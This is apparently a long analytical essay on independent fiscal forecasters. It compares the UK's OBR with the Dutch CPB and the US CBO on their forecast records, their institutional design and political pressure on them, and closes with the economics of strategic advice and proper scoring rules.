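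A fairer comparison is between the OBR and outsiders who forecast the same years. The OBR's 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that since 2010 the OBR had on average underestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and overestimated it at longer horizons. Outside forecasters had made the same pattern of errors. The OBR's June 2026 *Forecast evaluation report* makes the same comparison for 2024. In the table, errors are actual values minus forecasts, in percentage points, and borrowing is a share of GDP for the financial year 2024–25.

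| | OBR, one year ahead | Others, one year | OBR, two years | Others, two years | OBR, five years | Others, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Inflation | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Borrowing | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The OBR's growth forecasts missed by an average of 0.6 points in either direction, and the outside forecasters' by 0.5. For borrowing, the average errors were 1.9 for the OBR and 2.1 for the outside forecasters. The OBR did much worse only on inflation two years ahead, which it expected to be 0.9 per cent while the outside forecasters expected 2.4. It had underestimated how far higher energy prices would feed into wages and other prices.

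The OBR's good result for borrowing five years ahead was mostly luck. The figure comes from a scenario it drew up in July 2020, early in the pandemic. Spending turned out £216 billion higher than in that scenario, but tax and other receipts were also £180 billion higher, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

Every borrowing forecast in the table was too low. Chote calls this "a feature and not a bug", because the OBR bases its forecasts on stated policy and governments later decide to spend more. The June evaluation's figures for receipts and spending can be used to check how much of the error that explains. Added up, they break down the extra borrowing in 2024–25 as follows, in billions of pounds.

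| Reason borrowing was higher than forecast | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes in policy | 53 | 25 |
| The economy turned out differently | −28 | −2 |
| Changes in official classification | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else, including modelling errors | 39 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 65 |

Policy changes account for most of the first error but well under half of the second. The last row includes overestimates of company tax and underestimates of local government spending. These are mostly the OBR's own errors, and they made the public finances look healthier than they were. But both forecasts are for the same year, so they don't establish a pattern.

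The OBR's persistent error has been in forecasting productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the economy had grown by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and the OBR kept expecting productivity to recover at least part of its old pace. Chote thinks he cut the forecast four times. Under Hughes, the OBR first chose a forecast between the rates of the good years and the bad ones, then cut it again in November 2025.

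Small changes in the OBR's productivity assumption have a large effect on forecast government receipts. If the OBR lowers its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, forecast GDP is about 1.5 per cent lower after five years. With GDP of £2.9 trillion, that is £44 billion less output. Receipts are 39 per cent of GDP, so forecast receipts fall by about £17 billion a year.

The simplest explanation for the OBR's optimism about productivity is a sincere misjudgment, since outside forecasters, who had no budget to protect, were also too optimistic about medium-term growth. It still looks like optimism bias, because a high productivity forecast suits any chancellor. The OBR stayed more optimistic than the Bank of England until November 2025, and it may have waited longer because a downgrade would cause so much trouble, though there is no direct evidence of that. Fiscal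 rules usually apply three to five years ahead, and the OBR's record is weakest at the far end of that range.

### The mini-budget and the price of credibility

In September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth more than 1 per cent of GDP without an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England bought bonds to protect pension funds. The government soon abandoned most of the cuts. The OBR's protections had not helped because the law required two forecasts a year, but did not require one for every large decision.

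A later law, the "fiscal lock", closed that gap. Hughes said it would have triggered a forecast alongside the mini-budget or soon after, and that this would have reduced the uncertainty. Chote agreed with the aim but warned that the OBR cannot produce a forecast on demand, because each one takes about eight weeks and needs help from many departments.

The episode, often cited as proof of the OBR's value, is only suggestive, because investors had reason to dislike both the missing forecast and the tax cuts. They might have sold bonds even if the government had published an honest forecast, which would presumably have shown higher borrowing.

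Curtice and her colleagues cite three cross-country studies as evidence that effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent council, lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They multiply this by Britain's debt, roughly £3.1 trillion, to get a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

We can't use the estimate to value the OBR, because it covers fiscal rules and fiscal councils together. Britain has had fiscal rules since 1997, and the OBR arrived 13 years later, so only part of any saving could be due to it. The estimate is also for "effective" rules and councils, and Britain's may not qualify, since Hughes complained that its fiscal rules have lasted an average of only 1.8 years over the past decade. And investors probably already trusted the countries that adopt good rules and keep them.

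Applying the figure to the whole debt also assumes that the government pays the new interest rate on all of it, but most bonds pay what was agreed when they were sold. If the government had to replace a tenth of its debt each year, losing the benefit would cost £4 billion to £6 billion in the first year, and the annual cost would take a decade to reach the full amount. Debt interest in 2024–25 was £106 billion, so the headline claim implies that the bill would be between a third and a half higher without rules and a council. The estimate is a fair reason to think that credible budgeting saves money, but it isn't reliable enough to use in a budget.

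### The November 2025 Budget

The productivity downgrade of November 2025, worth about £16 billion according to an MP on the Treasury Committee, strained the exchange between the OBR and the Treasury. The Treasury and some journalists knew about it weeks before the public did. Anonymous briefings led to reports that the OBR kept changing its mind, that its forecast had improved at the last minute, and that it had colluded with the Treasury over which days' interest rates to use.

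Hughes wrote a letter to correct all three. He explained that the OBR had made its main economic judgments at the outset, including a higher forecast for earnings that offset much of the downgrade, and that it had chosen the dates for interest rates in the summer, before anyone could know whether they would help. He had meant to send the letter on Budget day, 26 November, but that morning outsiders opened the OBR's report on its website before its release. Hughes took responsibility for what he called "a technical but serious error" and resigned on 1 December.

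The investigators did not have time to examine properly whether the same thing had happened with other recent forecasts. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), a Treasury minister promised a further inquiry into that question. Curtice and her colleagues see the OBR's wide duties and small staff as part of the background, and suggest appointing a chief executive to run its operations.

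The fix made the OBR slightly more dependent on the Treasury. The National Cyber Security Centre advised the OBR to release sensitive reports through the government's website, so the Treasury now publishes them on its behalf. The chair of the MPs' committee stressed that the Treasury does not interfere with the content.

Tighter security does not stop the briefings. The Resolution Foundation proposes publishing the pre-measures forecast before the Budget, as the Dutch do, so that everyone gets it at once. Hughes pointed out that publishing everything on one day avoids weeks of argument about a forecast to which the government has not yet responded. But if ministers or officials are going to leak parts of the forecast anyway, it is better for the public to have all of it.

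### A new chair and a smaller margin

The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the two remaining members ran the OBR in the meantime. The Treasury Committee questioned Jonathan Haskel, an economist, on 15 July 2026 and published its consent the next day, as Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) records. The committee rebuked the Treasury for leaving so little time. Although the committee can veto an unsuitable chair, it can't make a government fill the post.

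The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), which examined the OBR's first 15 years, rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's role or independence. The MPs found that people often call for reform because they want the government to be able to spend more. They recommended an additional 10-year forecast, which would not affect the fiscal rules, and a parliamentary debate on the OBR's 50-year projections.

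A month later John Healey, the new chancellor, presented his first Budget. The OBR had given him a private assessment of the outlook on 20 July and finished its pre-measures economic forecast on 8 September, according to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Energy prices had risen sharply after the conflict in the Middle East. Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reported that fiscal headroom fell by more than £8 billion to £15 billion.

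The government still met its main rule, but the OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) describes the margin as small relative to the risks. The Budget raises borrowing in the near term and reduces it later. The OBR has to count stated policy in full, so its forecast already includes the later reduction. Healey may well deliver it, but past governments have often dropped such plans before they took effect.

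### Has the forecaster become a decision-maker?

The most serious criticism of the OBR is that it now makes policy. If a chancellor has £10 billion of headroom and the OBR's unelected forecasters revise it down by £16 billion, taxes go up or spending goes down.

Chote and Hughes answer that chancellors set the rules, choose how much headroom to keep and decide what to do when it shrinks. The OBR does not recommend policies, although by Chote's count 42 of the world's 55 fiscal councils do. Headroom averaged about £25 billion between 2010 and 2024, according to John Glen, an MP on the committee, and ordinary forecast revisions caused less trouble then. The last Conservative government cut headroom, and Rachel Reeves did not rebuild it in her first Budget.

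A rough calculation shows how little information the pass-or-fail verdict provides. Suppose the OBR's errors, excluding the effects of policy changes, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £40 billion, which is about the size of the error in its March 2024 forecast.

| Forecast headroom | Chance of meeting the rule |
|---|---|
| −£1 billion | 49% |
| £1 billion | 51% |
| £15 billion | 65% |
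| £23 billion | 72% |

When the forecast margin against a fiscal rule is close to zero, losing £2 billion of it lowers the chance of meeting the rule by two percentage points, but changes the result from a pass to a fail. The OBR has published probabilities of this kind since its early days, but they are of little use to ministers who call their rules "iron-clad".

Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, is not persuaded by the defence. He argues that what a rule allows will swing with every revision if it depends on a five-year forecast, so each report reveals either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Governments find it hard to cut running costs quickly, so they cut investment instead, and stop-go investment is wasteful. He adds that fiscal policy has been worse since 2010, which proves little given the shocks of the period. The rest of his argument is strong, but it is an argument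 against the rule and would apply whoever made the forecast. The Treasury's forecasts might have swung less only because ministers could quietly adjust them. Ministers can't adjust an independent forecast, so chancellors need to leave a larger margin.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies has proposed replacing the single test with a set of red, amber and green indicators. Hughes objects that governments would point to whichever indicator was green. The OBR already publishes such a set, and he never saw anyone pay attention to it.

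Ministers also design policies to suit the forecast. Care England's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) reports that two witnesses complained of this to a House of Lords inquiry. Ben Zaranko said governments favour measures whose effects the OBR can score over smaller or more innovative reforms, and Helen Miller said officials spend too much time gaming the scores. Hughes's account supports them. After the OBR explained in 2022 how it would credit policies that help the economy grow, the Treasury and other departments overwhelmed it with proposals. It took account of 19, but only six were left when it later ignored any that would change GDP by less than 0.1 per cent.

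Chote noticed that in ten years the Treasury had brought him many papers on the benefits of new measures, but none reporting that an old one had worked less well than expected. Seeing only favourable evidence can make even an honest forecaster too optimistic. The threshold reduces the number of papers promoting new measures, but a routine check on past measures would address the bias more directly.

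Some critics think the OBR is too sceptical of public spending. It assumes that each pound of public investment brings in 30 pence of private investment, and has published scenarios in which the pound adds £2 or displaces 50 pence. Others say it underestimates how much extra spending boosts demand. The June evaluation offers little support for that criticism in the case of the October 2024 Budget, since growth in 2025 fell short of the forecast by about as much as the boost the OBR had assumed. But US trade policy and other forces also affected growth that year, so one year is not enough to show whether the critics are right.

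The five-year horizon creates a further distortion, because the benefits of a new railway or better schools may take longer than that to appear. The proposed 10-year forecast would show some of those benefits. Chote warned that it would be meaningful only if governments set out their tax and spending policies for all ten years. One chancellor considered the idea during Chote's tenure and decided against it, and Chote suspects that governments don't want to reveal so much.

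The last complaint is that a chancellor can blame the OBR for a tax rise, and the OBR is badly placed to reply because it stays out of arguments about policy. Chote objects to claims that the OBR "forced" anyone to do anything. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, likewise holds chancellors responsible for thin margins, and wants the government to defend the OBR's independence clearly and regularly. Ministers have some reason not to, because an unpopular tax rise is easier to explain if the OBR seems to have required it.

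## The Dutch and American budget offices: two other ways to divide the work

Britain's OBR forecasts the economy, forecasts the budget and judges whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules. The Netherlands splits these jobs among three bodies. In the United States, Congress and the president each have a forecaster, and neither has to accept the other's numbers. Laura van Geest and Douglas Elmendorf, who used to run the Dutch and American offices, discussed all three arrangements with the Treasury Committee in May 2026.

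### Three jobs, three Dutch institutions

The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, dates from 1945. It forecasts growth, inflation, wages, unemployment and interest rates, and the finance ministry must by law base its budget on these figures. *Op drift of op koers?* ("Adrift or on course?"), a March 2025 review of Dutch forecasting by the independent Expertgroep realistisch ramen, describes the arrangement.

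The ministry then makes its own projection of taxes, spending and the deficit. The CPB makes one too, and van Geest said the two usually differ only slightly. The third body, the Council of State, judges whether the plans comply with the fiscal rules. In van Geest's example, the government has a spending ceiling of 200 and plans to spend 202. The CPB only reports the 202, and the Council of State decides whether the overshoot is acceptable.

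The CPB has more freedom than the OBR to doubt what ministers say they will do. When the government set aside large sums for defence, the CPB forecast lower spending because it did not believe the government could recruit the people and buy the equipment in time. It is more dependent on the government for individual tax measures, where it only checks that the government's estimates are reasonable, since making its own would take far more staff.

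The CPB publishes its main forecast in spring, and ministers use it to prepare the budget over the summer. In August it publishes an update, which ministers can take into account in their final decisions. On Budget Day in September it publishes a note on what the budget has changed, according to the Resolution Foundation's evidence to the Treasury Committee. The August forecast used to be secret, but people in government leaked it, and opposition parties complained that they were at a disadvantage. The CPB responded by publishing whatever had leaked. When the leaks continued, it began routinely publishing the August forecast.

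Dutch fiscal policy also makes each forecast less decisive. A new coalition sets a ceiling on spending for its four-year term and lets tax receipts rise and fall with the economy. If the CPB cuts its growth forecast and expected receipts fall by €5 billion, the deficit can grow by €5 billion without breaching the ceiling. In Britain, a £5 billion fall in expected receipts would reduce the chancellor's headroom by the same amount. Van Geest thought she had been "in an easier place" than the head of the OBR, mainly because the Dutch government makes its own budget forecast, so the CPB is not responsible for the number that everyone argues about. The spending ceiling probably helped as well.

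### Costing the manifestos

Before elections, the CPB also works out what parties' plans would do to the budget and the economy. Parties do not have to take part, but ten did for the twelfth edition, *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) ("Choices charted"). Each party submits a detailed list of measures, which the CPB compares with a baseline of unchanged policy. In the baseline, public spending rises by €30 billion between 2027 and 2030. The centrist D66 would have raised it by €49 billion and the right-wing liberal VVD by €21 billion. Nine of the ten would have let health spending grow more slowly than in the baseline.

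The CPB warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts, because it mostly ignores whether a government could carry out the measures. It considers the results most useful for comparing parties.

Parties see the first results in confidence and can revise their plans before publication. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (2021) defends this on the grounds that parties have no complex economic models of their own and cannot predict every effect of their choices. But seeing the results early also lets a party adjust its package until CPB's models give a good result, and a measure that does well in the models may not do well in practice.

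In 2025 the CPB replaced some of its figures with symbols. The budget tables still give amounts in euros, but the overview of long-term effects shows only whether an outcome would be above, below or equal to the baseline. Van Geest told MPs that parties soon realised an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough for an upward arrow. A plan that raised employment by 0.1 per cent could get the same arrow as one that raised it by 2 per cent. She expected parties to manipulate any threshold, though she gave no example of a party that had changed a policy to cross one.

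The case for arrows is that economists often know the direction of a long-term effect but not its size. Van Geest said that Dutch parties like to claim extra growth from education spending, but that the evidence on how much to expect is very limited. A decimal would suggest precision that the CPB does not have. But an arrow hides the difference between a small effect and a large one, and nobody can check it properly afterwards. In February 2026, MPs asked whether a single upward arrow for housing, rather than two, meant that the new coalition would fail to build 100,000 homes a year. CPB (2026) replied that it could not say how many homes the plans would produce because the indicator was qualitative, whereas a published range would have given the MPs more information.

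Van Geest compared the exercise to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by doing it badly but hardly ever wins. She thought its main benefit came after the election, because parties that have costed their plans find it easier to negotiate a coalition agreement. The CPB's own review, *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), found that parties, ministries and the media widely valued the 2021 costings, although some interviewees already found the long-term indicators of limited use.

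The CPB also publishes booklets of possible policies, with a rough estimate of what each would do. Van Geest wanted each type of party to find something it liked in them, so that the selection would not favour one side.

### The Dutch record

*Trefzekerheid CPB-ramingen 1991-2020* (Verstegen, 2021) evaluated three decades of the CPB's growth forecasts. The table gives the errors in its forecasts for the following year, in percentage points. Positive average errors mean the CPB was too optimistic.

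| Forecast for the following year | 1991–2020 | Without 2009 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, spring forecast | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average error, September forecast | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average size of error, spring forecast | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average size of error, September forecast | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The optimism comes almost entirely from the financial crisis and the pandemic. Leaving out those two years makes the CPB's record look slightly too good, because it removes the worst bad surprises and keeps the good ones, such as the late-1990s boom. Still, two unforeseeable recessions explain the optimism better than a wish to please ministers does. De Jong and Verbruggen, in *De niet voorspelde crisis*, found an average error of zero in the forecasts for 1971 to 2008. With the crises included, the CPB's bias is close to the 0.4 points that Frankel found in official forecasts from 33 countries. An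 independent forecaster can therefore have nearly the same average error as governments that stand to gain from optimism. Even without the crises, the CPB's forecasts were off by an average of a percentage point or more, in one direction or the other.

The government's budget projections have erred in the other direction. From 2004 to 2023 the budget balance was on average 0.4 per cent of GDP better than the ministry had forecast, and the average size of the error, whether too high or too low, was 1.6 per cent. Part of the pessimism was deliberate, because the Dutch lowered the growth forecast as a precaution, by half a percentage point from 1993 and a quarter of a point from 2001. They abandoned the practice in 2007.

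The large errors came later. In 2023 the government expected a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP and ended up with 0.4 per cent. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Omtzigt en Idsinga* (2025) records that the balance beat the forecast by an average of 2.7 per cent of GDP from 2021 to 2023, and that two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Folkert Idsinga, questioned the finance minister about large errors in the CPB's forecasts.

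The finance minister had already appointed the Expertgroep realistisch ramen to find the causes. It attributed about 60 per cent of the error in those years to unpredictable shocks, mainly the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Much of the rest arose because ministry officials had underestimated corporate tax almost every year since 2014 and departments had repeatedly budgeted for projects they could not carry out in time. Politicians had ignored warnings about this.

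Because the Dutch divide the work, we can see roughly whose errors mattered most. From 2021 to 2023, tax receipts exceeded the forecasts by nearly 3 per cent of GDP a year, but the ratio of tax receipts to GDP exceeded its forecast by only 0.7 percentage points a year. Comparing the ratios removes most of the effect of the CPB's errors in forecasting growth and inflation, because the forecast ratio uses forecast GDP and the actual ratio uses actual GDP. Most of the ministry's error on tax therefore came from the CPB's independent forecast, which the law required it to use.

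The CPB's own budget forecasts were not much better than the government's. In the three years, the budget balance was better than the government forecast by 3.0, 2.5 and 2.6 per cent of GDP, and better than the CPB forecast by 3.0, 2.4 and 2.2. In early 2025 the CPB was instead too optimistic. It put the 2024 deficit at 0.6 per cent of GDP, but the first official figure was 0.9, according to the CPB's *Budgettaire analyse Voorjaarsnota 2025* (2025). The Council of State (Raad van State) has advised the CPB and the ministry to be open about why their forecasts of the balance differ.

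### Congress's own forecaster

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) exists because Congress wanted a source of numbers that the president did not control. It works for both parties and has more than five times as many staff as the OBR. The president's Office of Management and Budget makes a separate forecast, and neither forecast is official in the British sense. Elmendorf said the attention each one gets depends on its credibility.

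By law, the CBO is supposed to estimate the budgetary effect of every bill that a congressional committee approves, before the full House or Senate votes. It never recommends a policy. It does not estimate the cost of campaign promises, partly because it needs the exact wording of a law. Elmendorf thought that filling in missing details would make an estimate less objective.

The CBO makes its own forecasts of tax revenue, with about ten people working on the basic forecast and a larger group on policy changes. Its analysts regularly talk to civil servants at the Treasury and elsewhere, but Elmendorf, as director, never discussed the estimates with the head of the president's budget office or with political appointees. This gave the CBO technical information while limiting opportunities for pressure. Elmendorf would like the OBR to make its own tax forecasts too. He said this would make them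 more clearly separate from the government's, but didn't promise that they would be more accurate.

Elmendorf traced the CBO's reputation for impartiality to its first years. Democrats controlled Congress and appointed the first director, who then published what people saw as a very negative review of proposals by a Democratic president, Jimmy Carter. Elmendorf said the office has had to keep earning that reputation since.

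### How the CBO compares with the White House

CBO (2023) compared its forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. In the table, errors are forecasts minus actual values, in percentage points, so a positive average means the forecasts were too high. The samples start between 1979 and 1984 and end in 2018 or 2021.

| | Average error: CBO | White House | Private | Root mean squared error: CBO | White House | Private |
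|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, two years | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Growth, five years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, five years | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Ten-year interest rate, five years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The White House was too optimistic about growth and unemployment, as we would expect of a forecaster with policies to promote. But this bias explains little of why its forecasts were less accurate than the CBO's. For two-year growth, the mean squared error is 2.25 for the White House and 1.69 for the CBO. The squared bias of 0.09 accounts for only about a sixth of that gap, and most of the rest comes from greater scatter in the White House's errors.

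The White House's interest-rate forecasts were less biased than the CBO's. This is weak evidence of honesty, because forecasting low interest rates also makes future deficits look smaller, and rates fell for most of the period. The CBO and private forecasters made nearly the same mistake. The CBO's errors were more consistent than the White House's. Subtracting each forecaster's average error, which is known only in hindsight, would reduce the root mean squared error from 1.2 to about 0.8 for the CBO, but only from 1.3 to 1.2 for the White House.

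The CBO's advantage in accuracy is small, and an earlier review, CBO (2013), found all three forecasters about equally accurate. Still, the CBO's record shows that a legislature can have its own forecaster that is about as accurate as the private consensus and less optimistic about growth than the president's forecaster.

The CBO overestimated the deficit two-thirds of the time from 1985 to 2022, and its forecasts missed by an average of 1.1 per cent of GDP in either direction (CBO, 2024). It then underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 per cent of GDP, largely because of actions the administration took after the forecast.

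### Disputes over the baseline

The CBO's forecast assumes that current laws stay in place and that changes already written into them take effect. For example, people could deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes from their taxable income in 2025, but the law cuts the limit to $10,000 after 2029. CBO (2025) includes the effects of that cut, no matter how likely Congress is to cancel it.

This matters most when a large tax cut is about to expire. Suppose the government will collect $5,300 billion if the cut expires and $5,000 billion if Congress extends it.

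| Baseline | Receipts in the baseline | Receipts if Congress extends the cut | Cost of the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law: the cut expires | 5,300 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Current policy: the cut continues | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The government collects the same revenue and has to borrow the same amount in both rows. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their bill to extend the 2017 tax cuts against a current-policy baseline, so the extension appeared to cost little or nothing. The CBO's own forecast, which they could not change, continued to assume current law.

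### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

The administration predicted that the bill would have a huge effect on growth, while the CBO estimated a very small one. At least three outside organisations made their own estimates, and Elmendorf told MPs that all three were close to the CBO's.

The two sides' general forecasts were just as far apart. In September 2025 the CBO expected growth of 1.4 per cent that year, 2.2 per cent in 2026 and about 1.8 per cent a year after that. The president's budget office expected about 3 per cent a year, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, a summary by the budget watchdog CRFB. The summary found that the CBO's forecasts were close to those of the Federal Reserve and most outside forecasters. Fortune (2025) quoted a White House spokesman who dismissed "doom-and-gloom forecasts" and said the president's policies would prove the forecasters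 wrong.

The CBO did not move its forecast towards the White House's. CBO (2026) raised its estimate of growth in 2025 to 1.9 per cent, which suggests that the September forecast was too pessimistic for that year. But it still expected 2.2 per cent in 2026 and 1.8 per cent in the two years after. It cited tariffs and lower immigration as drags on growth, and the new tax law as a boost. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* judged the January projections more pessimistic overall than those of September. That is reasonable evidence that the criticism did not make the CBO's forecast more optimistic, though it does not show whose forecast will be right.

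Other critics focused on the CBO's record. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) argued that the CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue and thereby discourages tax cuts, citing an average error of 6 per cent. That average measures the size of the errors, not their direction. Better evidence for the complaint is that the CBO has overestimated deficits more often than not. The CBO's January 2026 review, CBO (2026), shows that the agency's June 2024 forecast also underestimated revenue for 2025 by 6 per cent, or by 4 per cent excluding customs duties. The difference between those two figures is mostly due to tariffs imposed after the forecast.

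### When the decision-maker dislikes the forecast

In the earlier example, a government expects growth of 1.2 per cent and a deficit of 3.4 per cent, but wants to show a deficit of 3 per cent. A Dutch finance minister has to use the 1.2 per cent growth figure. She can still assume higher tax receipts or lower spending, but the CPB will publish its own deficit forecast and the Council of State will judge whether she has kept to the rules. An American president can publish a growth forecast of 2 per cent instead. A British chancellor has to change taxes or spending, or openly reject the official forecast.

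Van Geest said that Dutch governments can disagree with the CPB if they have evidence, and that the differences are never large enough to decide whether the government meets its rules. After the large forecast errors of 2021 to 2023, the finance minister asked independent experts to examine the forecasts, and the Dutch cabinet accepted their conclusions. A minister who wanted to weaken the forecaster could do so less visibly, for example by underfunding it. Van Geest considered this a bigger danger than the dismissal of a director, because everyone notices a dismissal.

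The American design leaves politicians free to ignore the forecast. Elmendorf recalled a senator once telling a CBO director "You are not God", and he agreed. When congressional leaders asked him whether they could do something, he replied that it was up to them. He said the CBO had influence but no power. Decades ago, when the United States had numerical deficit targets, the CBO's forecasts came under particular scrutiny. A forecaster attracts more pressure when its numbers limit what politicians can do, which is also why the OBR gets so much of the blame in Britain.

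Under the American arrangement, an honest forecast may not affect the decision. In 2025 Congress passed the tax bill despite having the CBO's estimate and several outside estimates that agreed with it on growth. John Grady, an MP on the committee, pointed out that public debt is about 45 per cent of GDP in the Netherlands, about 100 per cent in Britain and higher still in the United States. He attributed the lower Dutch debt to the habit of making parties confront the numbers before and after elections. That may have helped, but coalition government and different attitudes to debt could also explain the gap.

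## What gives a separate forecaster reason to be honest

Moving a forecast out of the finance ministry removes one motive to slant it, because the new forecaster has no deficit cap to meet. But she may still want the government to make a particular decision. Even if she doesn't, the way people judge her record can reward a misleading forecast.

### Advice from someone who wants something else

The standard model of slanted advice comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser knows something that the decision-maker does not, the two want slightly different things, and the adviser faces no penalty for lying. In an example with invented numbers, a committee is deciding how much to raise an interest rate. The right rise is between 0 and 1 percentage point, with every value equally likely. The committee wants to match the right figure, but only the adviser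 knows it. The adviser always wants a rise 0.1 points larger than the right one, and the committee knows this.

If the committee believed any number the forecaster gave, she would add 0.1 to the truth. The committee would learn to subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and before long her numbers would carry no information. A reader who subtracts a ministry's known bias from its forecasts has the same problem once the ministry expects the correction.

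The committee can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the adviser reports only whether the right rise is "small", meaning below 0.3, or "large". The committee responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". If the right rise is 0.25, the adviser would like 0.35. A rise of 0.15 misses that by 0.2 and a rise of 0.65 misses it by 0.3, so she truthfully says "small". If the right rise is exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so she has no preference. If it is above 0.3, she prefers the committee's response to "large" and truthfully says so.

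When the gap between the two sides' goals is *b*, the cutoff between two messages is 1/2 − 2*b* (derived in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare). Smaller gaps allow more messages. The last column is the root mean squared difference between the committee's decision and the right one.

| Gap | Most messages the committee can believe | Cutoffs | Committee's typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
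| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

Once the gap reaches 0.25, the committee ignores the adviser and always chooses 0.5.

In this model, the adviser's bias makes the committee's decisions less accurate, but it does not push them up on average, because the committee allows for it. The adviser is worse off too, because both sides prefer the more informative exchange when their losses grow with the square of how far the decision is from the one they want (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). A government that nobody believes therefore has a selfish reason to hand its forecast to someone more neutral.

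The result depends on the committee knowing how large the gap is. Voters and investors often don't know, and then some of the slant misleads them. Independence narrows the gap only if the new forecaster's goals are closer to the listener's than the minister's were. A fiscal council full of people who dislike deficits would also have a gap, in the opposite direction.

People can eventually compare an official forecast with the outcome, so lying in one carries some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cases like this as a middle ground between statements that carry no penalty for lying and evidence that an adviser can withhold but not fake. If outcomes make it possible to penalize lying, the next problem is how to design the penalty.

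### Scores that reward honesty

One obvious reward scheme, in which an employer pays a forecaster whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose she thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. She earns 0.6 on average if she reports that rain is certain, and less if she reports any other probability.

A proper scoring rule is one under which no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report scores lower. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a probability *r* scores 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − 2r² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, her expected score is

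p² + (1 − p)² − 2(r − p)².

The forecaster chooses only her report *r*, so she does best by setting it equal to her belief *p*. If she believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives her an expected score of 0.52, while reporting 0.8 gives her 0.44. Another strictly proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train large language models on this score.

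The penalty has to outweigh whatever else the forecaster wants. Suppose each extra 0.1 on her report moves the decision enough to be worth 0.04 to her. Adding 0.4*r* to the score above makes *p* + 0.1 her best report. If the employer doubles the scores, the slant halves to 0.05, but no finite reward removes it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) proved more generally that nobody can guarantee truthful reports when forecasters have their own interest in the decision. The decision-maker has to trade off how much the forecast influences the decision, how much to spend on rewards and how much manipulation to accept. They also found that the quadratic rule minimizes the worst possible manipulation.

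*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) offers scoring rules that compensate experts for their stake in a decision, which makes them report truthfully. To use these rules, the decision-maker has to know how much that stake is worth to the experts. Institutional separation is meant to reduce the stake itself, so that nobody has to measure it.

### When the forecast guides a choice

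Even a forecaster with no interest in the decision can have a reason to lie. The first part of the formula, p² + (1 − p)², is the score an honest forecaster expects, and it ranges from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a certainty. A forecaster whose report guides a choice can therefore raise its expected score by steering the decision-maker towards the more predictable option. Weather forecasters don't have this incentive, because they can't make the weather more predictable.

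Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher reported probability, then scores the forecaster on that option alone, since nobody sees how the other would have turned out.

| Report for A | Report for B | Option chosen | Forecaster's expected score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.52 | 0.6 |
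| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.82 | 0.1 |

By giving a falsely low forecast for A, the forecaster raises her own score but cuts the chance of success from 60 per cent to 10. Her lie is never tested, because A is not chosen. Her forecast of 10 per cent for B is honest, so over a hundred decisions like this one, about ten would succeed, and an auditor who compared her published forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

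Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and proved that no symmetric scoring rule can fix it for a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to say in advance which are good (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*). Quadratic and logarithmic scores are symmetric.

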